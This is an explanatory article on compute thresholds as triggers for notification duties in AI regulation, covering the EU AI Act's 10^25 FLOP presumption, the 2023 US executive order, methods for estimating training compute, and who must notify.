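# Compute thresholds as triggers for notification duties in AI regulation, and whom they reach

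## What a compute threshold is and how it triggers a notice

A compute threshold is a fixed number of computing operations, or of operations per second, above which a legal duty applies. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, the first was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked when he took office. The European Union included one in its AI Act of 2024, and US states have since passed laws with their own thresholds. Often the threshold triggers a notification duty, which requires someone to tell an authority, without being asked, that a model or a set of machines has exceeded it. This duty is lighter than having to test a model, publish documents about it or get permission to build it, though a law can attach all of these duties to the same threshold.

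### Operations and operations per second

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. Training sets those numbers by running large amounts of data through the model and adjusting the parameters. The AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, likewise describe training as the "fitting" of a system's "learnable parameters". For a large language model, most of the training happens in one long run on broad data, called pre-training, which is usually followed by shorter rounds called fine-tuning. Using the finished model to answer requests is a separate activity, called inference.

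Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model, though which operations belong in the total is disputed. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the compute that a task uses to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed, which doesn't by itself determine how far the car has gone.

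*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the calculation with Nvidia's A100 processor, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI work. Running at that speed for a week, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations (FLOP), and the total for several processors is that figure multiplied by their number. At the same speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 10,000 A100s a year.

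The legal thresholds are further apart than they look. The number 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros, and each step up in the exponent adds a zero, so 10^26 is ten times 10^25. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, compared with $7 million for 10^25. They assumed the developer rents Nvidia's newer H100 processor at $1.80 an hour, a price they call rather optimistic, and they left out staff costs and any computing outside the main run.

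### The four parts of a trigger

Every rule of this kind specifies the quantity to measure, the number it must pass, when the duty to notify arises, and who must notify (the duty-holder). Two rules with the same number can reach quite different people if the other parts differ.

The most important choice is which quantity to measure. A rule can measure one model's training compute, as the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP does. That figure is tied to a particular model and the developer that decided to build it. The count also stops when the model is finished. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing regimes, found several thresholds for training compute but no legal duty that depends on the compute used for inference.

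A rule can instead set its threshold by the capacity of a computing cluster, a set of machines networked closely enough to work on one training run. Capacity is given in FLOP/s or in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the combined speed of the cluster's chips. A cluster has this capacity whether or not anyone trains a model on it. A cluster rated at 10^20 FLOP/s, the figure in the 2023 US order, could in theory perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Its owner could also use it only to run finished models for customers. Heim and Koessler note in a footnote that such a threshold concerns the "mere possession" of machines.

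The remaining option is to measure the computing that a customer rents. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that they could use these records to calculate total operations. But the records don't show what the computing was used for. Lawmakers can limit the rule to training, as the 2023 order did for foreign customers of US cloud companies, but someone must then determine what the customer is doing on the rented machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies an unstated technical assumption in the order, that cloud companies can recognise and report the relevant training. So training compute is the only one of the three quantities that measures what went into making a particular model.

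The threshold is a policy choice, and proposals differ widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify thresholds. The training compute that would trigger licensing or monitoring ranges from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Hardware thresholds start at 16 H100s in one proposal and 10^18 FLOP/s in another. Several proposals would also ban the activity above a higher threshold.

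A fixed threshold also covers more models as training compute grows. Heim and Koessler wrote that in July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above the US threshold of 10^26 operations, while a handful of models probably exceeded the EU threshold of 10^25. The compute used to train notable models had been growing about fourfold a year since 2010, a rate at which it increases tenfold in about twenty months.

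The duty to notify can arise when the compute count passes the threshold, when the developer learns that it will, or earlier. The EU requires notice without delay and within two weeks at most. The US Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a draft rule published in the Federal Register to carry out the 2023 order, would have required companies to report every quarter, including on any intention to develop a qualifying model or cluster within the next six months. An early trigger gives the authority time to act, but some of the reported plans will never be carried out.

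Who must notify tends to depend on what the threshold measures, because the law needs someone who has the figure. That is the developer for training compute, the owner for a cluster, and the cloud company for rented computing. A rule about dangerous models can therefore apply to cluster owners and cloud companies that have never made one.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is an indirect measure of the harm that regulators worry about. Heim and Koessler, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defend its use for a limited purpose, which is to pick out the few models that deserve attention before an authority knows much about any of them. They argue that compute has practical advantages for this purpose that more direct measures of danger lack.

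One advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate the total compute before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data. The developer has a strong commercial reason to do so when a run may need tens of thousands of processors. Capabilities cannot be tested until a model exists, and users cannot be counted until there is a product. An authority that wants to know how a developer is protecting a model from theft during training therefore needs a measure that is available in advance.

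Heim and Koessler also argue that outsiders can check the compute figure. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model's architecture or training data, so checking need not expose trade secrets. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States under the 2023 order, and the United Kingdom all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* likewise treats verifying training runs, both declared and undeclared, as an unsolved challenge.

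Compute is harder to game than test scores if the architecture and training method stay the same, because a developer who cuts compute then gets a weaker, less worrying model. With test scores, a company can train a model to do badly on the tests that count and well on everything else. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms steadily lower the compute needed for a given ability, but they regard this as ordinary progress, not evasion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes ways around a threshold that look more deliberate, including distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and splitting a run across reporting boundaries.

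The last advantage of a high compute threshold is that it applies to the developers who spend most and spares start-ups and university groups, because compute costs money. This advantage also weakens over time if the threshold is fixed. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continues, a run of 10^26 operations will cost a tenth as much after about seven years, and organisations with quite modest budgets could exceed the threshold.

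Compute thresholds make sense only if compute is related to risk. More compute predictably lowers a model's loss, the measure of its prediction errors, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these correlations is imperfect and that compute is therefore "only a very crude proxy for risk". Some high-compute models will be harmless, and some small models, for instance in biology, may be dangerous. They also concede that nobody knows where the threshold should be set, or even whether it should be raised or lowered over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since the same ability then takes less compute, but also a reason to raise it, since more small developers then come within reach. For now, LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, prefers compute thresholds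 to thresholds that apply to whole companies, but it warns that without regular updating a law may soon fail to cover what its drafters had in mind.

Their recommendations follow from these concessions. A crude measure should trigger only light, provisional duties, and burdensome, lasting ones should wait for a better measure. Compute should therefore determine which developers must notify the authority and examine their models closely, and the results of that examination should determine, with few exceptions, what safeguards the models need. Other fields of law already work like this. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify which online platforms must then assess their risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the same two-stage arrangement. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* does too,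 but Heim co-wrote it, so it is hardly independent support. *Beyond Training* is stronger support because it mainly criticizes training thresholds for missing what happens once a model is in use, yet still regards them as a useful pre-screen.

Scaling laws relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it, so they give a regulator no information about the owner of a data center. Heim and Koessler limit their case to training compute. They also support requiring the largest cloud companies to check who their customers are, but for a different reason, which is that a high enough threshold would affect only a handful of firms.

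### Uninvolved parties and over-inclusion

An uninvolved party is someone who comes under one of these rules without having trained the model or run the project that the rule targets. A rule can reach such a person in three ways.

The simplest way to reach the owners of computing clusters is for the law to bind them directly. Section 4.2 of the 2023 order required reports from companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large enough cluster, even if they had not trained anything on it (Federal Register, 2023).

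A cloud company may also report its customers. If it cannot tell what a customer is running, it has an incentive to report that customer to be safe. The authority then holds the name of someone who may only have been serving a finished model, although the rule targets customers who train a model above the threshold.

Finally, even people with nothing to report may bear the cost of showing it. Under the Commerce Department's draft in the Federal Register, a company that planned a large training run, filed a report and then dropped the plan would have had to file seven more quarterly reports over nearly two years, each affirming that nothing had changed, though these could be brief. A notice costs little for a developer who already has the compute figure, but people who first have to find out whether they are covered incur most of the expense before any notice.

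A threshold is over-inclusive when it catches a developer whose model exceeds it but does not pose the risk the rule is meant to address. Heim and Koessler expect this wherever the threshold is below the compute used to train the most advanced models of the day, which gives the authority a margin of safety but burdens some companies whose models later prove harmless. To address this, the EU lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though its training compute exceeds the threshold.

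The two problems need different fixes. Raising the training-compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would free many developers of harmless models from having to notify, but it would not help cluster owners. To help them, lawmakers would have to change the cluster threshold or who must report, and neither change would help developers.

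## How the computing used to train a model is counted

Nobody directly counts the operations in a training run, so developers compare an estimate with the legal threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to make this estimate for the AI Act. They do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) give a fuller technical account in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The guidelines depart from the study's advice in several places. Both describe the same two methods, one based on the machines and the other on the model and its data.

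### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method takes the sum shown earlier for Nvidia's A100, which multiplied chips by time and peak speed, and adds a fourth factor:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran and H the peak speed of one chip. The new factor, U, is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

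Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed achieved during training, is the hard part to estimate. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data to move through memory or for an earlier calculation to finish, and Erben and colleagues put utilisation for language models at usually between 20% and 60%. In one of the European Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 hours of H100 time to train. At a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the training compute comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The same hours would give about 2.6 × 10^23 at 20% utilisation and 7.9 × 10^23 at 60%.

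An H100 GPU with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, running at 40% utilisation, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. Dividing a threshold by the hourly figure gives the number of GPU-hours needed to reach it, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.

The price of a GPU-hour depends on the contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 cloud companies and buyers, put an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. Renting at short notice costs much more. IntuitionLabs, a site that compares rental prices, lists Amazon's on-demand rate at $6.88 per H100-hour. The table uses both prices.

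| Training compute | Where the figure appears | H100-hours | Cost at $2.35 | Cost at $6.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU's indicative test for a general-purpose AI model | 69,000 | $163,000 | $478,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU's presumption of systemic risk | 6.9 million | $16 million | $48 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2023 US order | 69 million | $163 million | $478 million |

A company with 64 H100s, which fill eight ordinary servers, could reach 10^23 FLOP in about 45 days. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, and a cluster of 100,000 would reach 10^26 in the same time.

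These costs cover only computing, and only for the hours the run uses. A developer that needs the machines for a month but has a one-year contract also pays for eleven idle months, unless it has other work for the machines.

Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations, quoted earlier, is less than half the lower figure in the table. Part of the gap comes from the lower rental price they assumed, and the rest comes from utilisation. At their $1.80 an hour, $7 million buys about 3.9 million H100-hours, and the chips would have to run at roughly 70% of their 16-bit peak to finish in that time. At the 2026 contract price, 10^25 operations cost about $11 million at 60% utilisation and $33 million at 20%. SemiAnalysis put the same contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025, so the cost of reaching any of these thresholds rose by almost 40% in five months.

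### Counting from the model and its data

The parameter method needs no information about chips. For most large language models it is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens used in training, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the developer runs the same text through the model several times, each pass counts toward D.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two of these. The backward pass, which then calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about four.

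Because the formula multiplies a model's size by the amount of training data, a small model can have more training compute than a large one. One of the European Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training data, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, above the 10^23 threshold.

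The formula needs adjusting for some designs. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so Erben and colleagues count only the active ones. Parameters frozen during training need four operations each instead of six. Some image models apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture, so the parameter count alone gives too low a figure. Very long texts also add work that the formula leaves out, though usually not much. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

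### How far the methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and earlier work that they cite put the largest difference at about a factor of two. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together. (The annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean, which comes out slightly lower.)

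The European Commission lets a provider use any method, as long as the provider believes the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must also document its assumptions and how uncertain they are. On average, the two methods' estimates differ by more than 30%. A developer that gets 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP from one method and 1.2 × 10^25 from the other has to decide which is more accurate, and only the higher figure exceeds the 10^25 threshold.

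One reason for the gap is that the hardware method includes everything the chips did, whether or not it counts under the law. If two programs share a chip, current tools cannot measure how much of it each one used. The parameter method can assign operations to each stage of training, but it requires knowing the model's design and the size of its dataset, which developers often keep secret. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators because it is simple and reveals less, but warn that it works badly if the legal definition excludes some techniques. The Commission's definition excludes several, so a provider that uses the hardware method must track those techniques separately or accept a total that is too high.

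### What goes into the total

A recital of the AI Act (an explanatory passage before the articles) defines the compute counted towards the 10^25 threshold as the computation used to improve a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", for example in pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The 10^23 test counts only the computing that directly updates the model's parameters.

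Erben and colleagues would count a technique's computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The table compares the two approaches for the 10^25 threshold.

| Stage | EU guidelines | Joint Research Centre study |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | In | In |
| Fine-tuning | In | In |
| Reinforcement learning | In, except training a separate reward model | In, including the attempts the model generates to learn from |
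| Synthetic data, private | In, including discarded samples | Out, if others could reuse the data |
| Synthetic data, public | Out | Out |
| Abandoned runs and failed experiments | Out | Out |
| Merged models | In, for every model in the merger | In, but any shared base counts once |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Out | Out |
| Answering users | Out | Out |

Fine-tuning has usually added little to the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of fine-tuning for Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Training after a model's release can also count. The European Commission treats any later training by the same provider as part of the same model's life, so the compute it uses is added to the model's total.

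The clearest disagreement is over synthetic data, meaning training material that a model has generated. The guidelines include the computing used to generate it, unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Generating the samples can take more computing than training on them, even though it requires only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter for each token. If the samples are the same length and the same model generates them and trains on them, generating 100 takes more than three times as many operations as training on ten.

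Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, because they see such data as more like a dataset than a part of training. They add that this compute is hard to measure, since developers keep different shares of what they generate and one well-known dataset drew on 17 models, many of them closed. They also don't want the rules to favour a company that buys such data over one that generates its own. But they acknowledge that the recital names synthetic data generation among the activities that count, which makes their position hard to square with the Act. The Commission's exception for public data oddly lets a developer lower its count by publishing the data.

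Abandoned training runs do not count toward the total because they help the final model only through what people learn from them. The European Commission's guidelines exclude exploratory research for the same reason. But an abandoned run would count if the developer used its parameters as the starting point for the next run, because the guidelines include the computing used to train any existing parameters that go into a model.

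Different definitions can give very different totals for merged models. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one mixture-of-experts model, the guidelines count the training of all ten, which gives 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, which gives 10^25, because they doubt that combining models creates abilities that none of them had. They admit that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, though they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so. Averaging several snapshots from a single run is common and adds almost nothing to the total under either approach.

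The guidelines also exclude the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning and the larger model in distillation. They do not count calculations repeated to save memory either. Erben and colleagues would go further by letting developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. The Commission allows the 30% margin but not this exemption.

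### Computing for users and for reinforcement learning

Answering users takes a forward pass for every token, so it uses the same kind of arithmetic as training. If this computing counted toward the threshold, a model with 100 billion parameters that processed a trillion tokens a day for its customers would use about 2 × 10^23 operations a day and pass 10^25 in 50 days, without becoming any more capable. The total would depend mostly on how popular the model was, and the developer could not know it before release.

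The case for leaving out the computing a model uses to produce answers is weaker when developers can improve each answer by using more of it. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce several answers and select the best. Erben and colleagues accept that a smaller model may reach advanced abilities this way, which weakens the link between training compute and capability. They still exclude this computing because it happens downstream of the developer. A threshold on training compute can therefore miss a model that performs well because its users devote a lot of computing to each answer.

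If the developer uses the same techniques to produce training data, the computing does count. Reinforcement learning often works this way, because the model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained by having it play Go against itself, is an extreme example. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and updating the parameters on that move took about 10^11, so the search accounted for more than 99% of the computing.

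In the simple parameter formula, D covers only the tokens a model trains on, so a developer has to add about two operations per parameter for every token the model generates during training. The hardware method includes those operations automatically if the developer runs them on its own machines.

Until recently, counting the compute used after pre-training made little difference to a language model's total. For Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, one common method of training on human preferences took about 5 × 10^20 operations. Pre-training the underlying model had taken 4 × 10^25, roughly 80,000 times as many. But Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025, spent about 20% of its compute on training after pre-training, which they say they would not have predicted a year earlier. The evidence is thin, because DeepSeek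 was the only maker of reasoning models that had shared much detail about its training.

Reinforcement learning after pre-training could push a model past a threshold. If pre-training uses 9 × 10^24 operations and later reinforcement learning makes up 20% of the total, the total is about 1.1 × 10^25, which is above a threshold of 10^25. A developer that estimated only the pre-training run would not have expected to notify anyone.

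### Number precision and integer operations

Chips can store numbers using more or fewer bits. Using fewer bits is less precise but faster, and halving the number of bits typically doubles the number of operations a chip can do each second. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues recommend the same approach, because a model trained on 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of operations on 16-bit numbers.

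The peak speed in the hardware formula has to match the precision of the numbers the chips worked with. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that trained in 8 bits but entered the 16-bit speed would report about half the true figure. When programs with different precisions share the same chips, Erben and colleagues suggest using the speed for the lowest precision, which may overstate the total.

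They are less consistent about BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations on one-bit numbers. They suggest that the six in the parameter formula might fall as low as 0.16 for such models. But they derive that number from energy savings, and using less energy per operation does not reduce the number of operations. With their adjustment, a model that would otherwise count as 10^25 FLOP would count as less than 3 × 10^23.

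Chips can also multiply integers (whole numbers), but the AI Act's threshold covers only floating-point operations. The 2023 US order covered "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not lower its count by switching to integer arithmetic. For models trained in the usual 16-bit floating-point format, the two wordings give practically the same total. Read literally, the US phrase also covers the integer operations that any computer program uses for bookkeeping, such as working out memory addresses, which neither formula tries to count.

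### Who can do the sum

A developer's estimate of training compute becomes more reliable as training approaches. According to Erben and colleagues, the developer typically has rough figures for the parameter count and amount of data one to three months before training, and a reliable estimate in the last two weeks. The hardware method also requires a forecast of utilisation, but breakdowns rarely affect utilisation much. During the training of Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, which reduced utilisation by an estimated 1%. Plans for reinforcement learning and synthetic data can change later, so the European Commission expects providers whose first estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring the total.

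Some developers lack information they need for the calculation. A company that buys generated text through another firm's online service usually knows neither the size of the model nor the chips it ran on, so it can't use either formula. The guidelines still count the computing used to generate the text if the text is not public, so the company has to approximate the amount and explain its method. Someone who modifies another company's model usually can't find out how much computing the original training used, because few developers publish that figure.

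A cloud company's billing records give only an upper limit on a customer's training compute, as Erben and colleagues point out, and so does the machine activity the company can see. A more precise figure would require measuring more closely what the machines were doing.

Regulators, who start with the least information, can ask a provider for both estimates and compare them. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of misreporting. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so gaps below a factor of ten are hard to interpret. A provider that used 2 × 10^25 operations and reported 9 × 10^24 would probably not stand out.

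## The European Union's notice for models above 10^25 operations

The AI Act requires notice only for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from such models' "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

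The duty to notify falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. A provider that has a contractor develop its model would need the contractor's compute figure to know whether it must notify. Providers outside the EU have the same duty and, as the European Commission explains in its 2025 guidelines, must appoint a representative in the EU before putting a model on the market there. Articles 51 and 52, which contain the notification rules, put no duty on cloud companies or the owners of computing clusters.

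### The presumption above 10^25

Under Article 51, a model enters the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission has yet to specify the tests needed to judge capabilities, so the Act adds a presumption based on training compute. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities when its training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP, unless the provider overturns the presumption.

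The presumption applies only to general-purpose models. A developer does not have to give notice of a model that can only forecast the weather, however much compute it took to train.

Read literally, Article 52 would require notice from anyone whose model matches the capabilities of the most advanced ones, even if training took less than 10^25 operations. The European Commission reads it more narrowly. In a footnote to its guidelines, it requires notice only when training compute passes 10^25 operations or when someone modifies an existing high-impact model with enough extra compute, generally more than a third of the original amount. On that reading, a provider that reaches the same capabilities with less compute could be subject to the safety duties for systemic-risk models without having to notify the Commission, which would have to find the model itself.

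### When the notice is due

The notice is due within two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The second date usually comes first because developers allocate the computing in advance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112* page. The notice can therefore be due before training ends.

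The Commission's guidelines make the deadline earlier still. Under them, providers should estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts and notify within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10^25. For example, a developer that settles its plan on 1 March and expects to use 2 × 10^25 operations would have to notify by 15 March. If it started training on 10 March with 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the model would pass 10^25 around 8 April and training would end around 7 May, more than seven weeks after the deadline.

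The notice can also come before the provider's other duties begin. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission treats those duties as starting when the model meets the compute threshold, which in this example is 8 April.

Because a provider's later training also counts, a model released below 10^25 operations could pass the threshold months later. The two-week notice period would then start when the provider learned that further training would take the model past the threshold.

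A developer may give early notice of a model and then abandon the training run. Article 52 has no procedure for withdrawing the notice, but it also does not require the quarterly follow-up reports that the US draft rule would, so the developer only has to make a single filing.

### What the notice contains

Article 52 requires the notice to include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this is mainly the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures (such as 2.3 × 10^25), and a description of how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations. The Commission accepts an error of 30%, so a reported 2.3 × 10^25 could mean an actual figure from about 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25.

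Providers send the notice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, through a secure platform called EU SEND. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists the other documents that providers submit through the platform, including incident reports and requests for reassessment.

A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 operations for its model sends no notice, so the Commission has no calculation to check. The Commission can still ask for the model's technical documentation, which must cover the computing used in training, but it first has to suspect that the estimate is wrong.

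### Arguing that a model is an exception

Article 52 allows a provider to argue, in the same notice, that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. This is the Act's main safeguard against covering models that cross the threshold but pose no such risk. The European Commission describes two forms the argument can take.

The more promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises including details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and how the provider prepared the data. A provider seeking an exemption will probably disclose far more than one that accepts the classification. The arguments succeed only if they "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

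The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of the notice. It says the level of capability that counts as high-impact is not fixed, and that it will consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25. The provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations should therefore have a better case each year as the leading models improve. But the provider has to make that case early, and if it notifies before training, it can offer only predictions about the model.

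The provider's other option is to argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its high-impact capabilities. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or planned limits on who can use it. Those count only towards the provider's duty to reduce the risk. This seems to leave the provider with no argument, since the Act defines systemic risk largely through the capabilities that the provider has conceded.

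Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft of the decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Arguing for an exception does not suspend the systemic-risk duties. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold. If it accepts, they end only when the provider learns of the decision. Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision, so a provider with a harmless model may have to meet the full duties for some time before the Commission lifts them.

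Acceptance is also provisional. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision, and can separately designate the model.

### Designating models the threshold misses

The European Commission can also designate models that never pass 10^25 operations but are as capable or influential as those that do. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts, which has 60 members according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). An annex to the Act lists the criteria, and the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software and may get much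 of their capability from these tools rather than from pre-training.

The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified it but did not. That provider has been bound by the systemic-risk duties since its model met the condition, and the Commission can fine it. A provider whose model is designated despite falling below the threshold takes on the duties only when it learns of the designation.

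A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, and again six months after each refusal. It must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. Article 52 gives this right only to providers of designated models and does not mention providers whose models entered the class by passing 10^25 operations, even if newer models have since far surpassed theirs.

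Under the designation power, the Commission has to find dangerous models below the threshold itself. In early 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported for the news service MLex on an internal document that listed the detailed criteria for designation among the rules to set aside for the year. The Commission can still designate models without further rules, but providers below the threshold have less basis for predicting when it would do so.

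### The separate 10^23 test

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do many distinct tasks competently. This definition includes no number, so a small developer may struggle to tell whether its model qualifies. The European Commission therefore added an indicative test in its guidelines, under which a model probably counts if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, speech, or images or video from text.

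The figure of 10^23 operations is based on a passage in the Act that treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. Training such a model typically takes about that much compute. The Commission changed the number after a public consultation. Some of its earlier examples of billion-parameter models had used less compute, but the Commission decided that they did not represent the models the Act should cover, because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research.

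The kind of output matters because a model trained on language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission says no other type of output allows this to the same degree. The Commission also includes image and video generators because they can produce varied material, though it accepts that their abilities are usually narrower.

A model can pass the test and still not be a general-purpose model. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech. It generates text and has ten times the compute in the test, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The same goes for models that only read text aloud, sharpen images or compose songs. A chess program or a weather model trained with 10^24 operations fails the test because it produces none of the listed outputs. A model trained with fewer than 10^23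 operations can also count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

A provider whose model was trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations has to work out for itself whether the duties for general-purpose models apply, write the documentation and publish a summary of its training data. It does not have to notify the European Commission. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page lists notification only among the duties for systemic-risk models.

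This spares many small developers a filing, but it leaves the AI Office without a register of the companies it supervises. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, an outside group, has tried to count the public summaries. It reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) that it had found 39 and believed another 20 were missing. The second figure is a preliminary judgement about which models the rules cover, and there is no official list to compare it with.

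### Research, internal use and open-source models

The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A laboratory that trains a model above 10^25 operations only to study it, and never supplies it, appears to fall outside the notification duty. The exclusion does not delay the notice for a model that the developer intends to release, because Recital 112 provides for notice during training. The European Commission describes the duty as covering systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market", so it depends on what the developer intends. The Act does not make clear whether a developer that has not decided must notify.

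A company that uses a model only internally could still owe a notice. A provider can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

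Releasing a model as open source exempts its provider from some duties, but only if the model is below 10^25 operations. To qualify, the provider must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, must not charge for it, and must publish its parameters along with information about its architecture and use. The table lists the remaining duties, based on the European Commission's summary.

| Duty | General-purpose model without systemic risk | The same, if open-source | Systemic-risk model, open-source or not |
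|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

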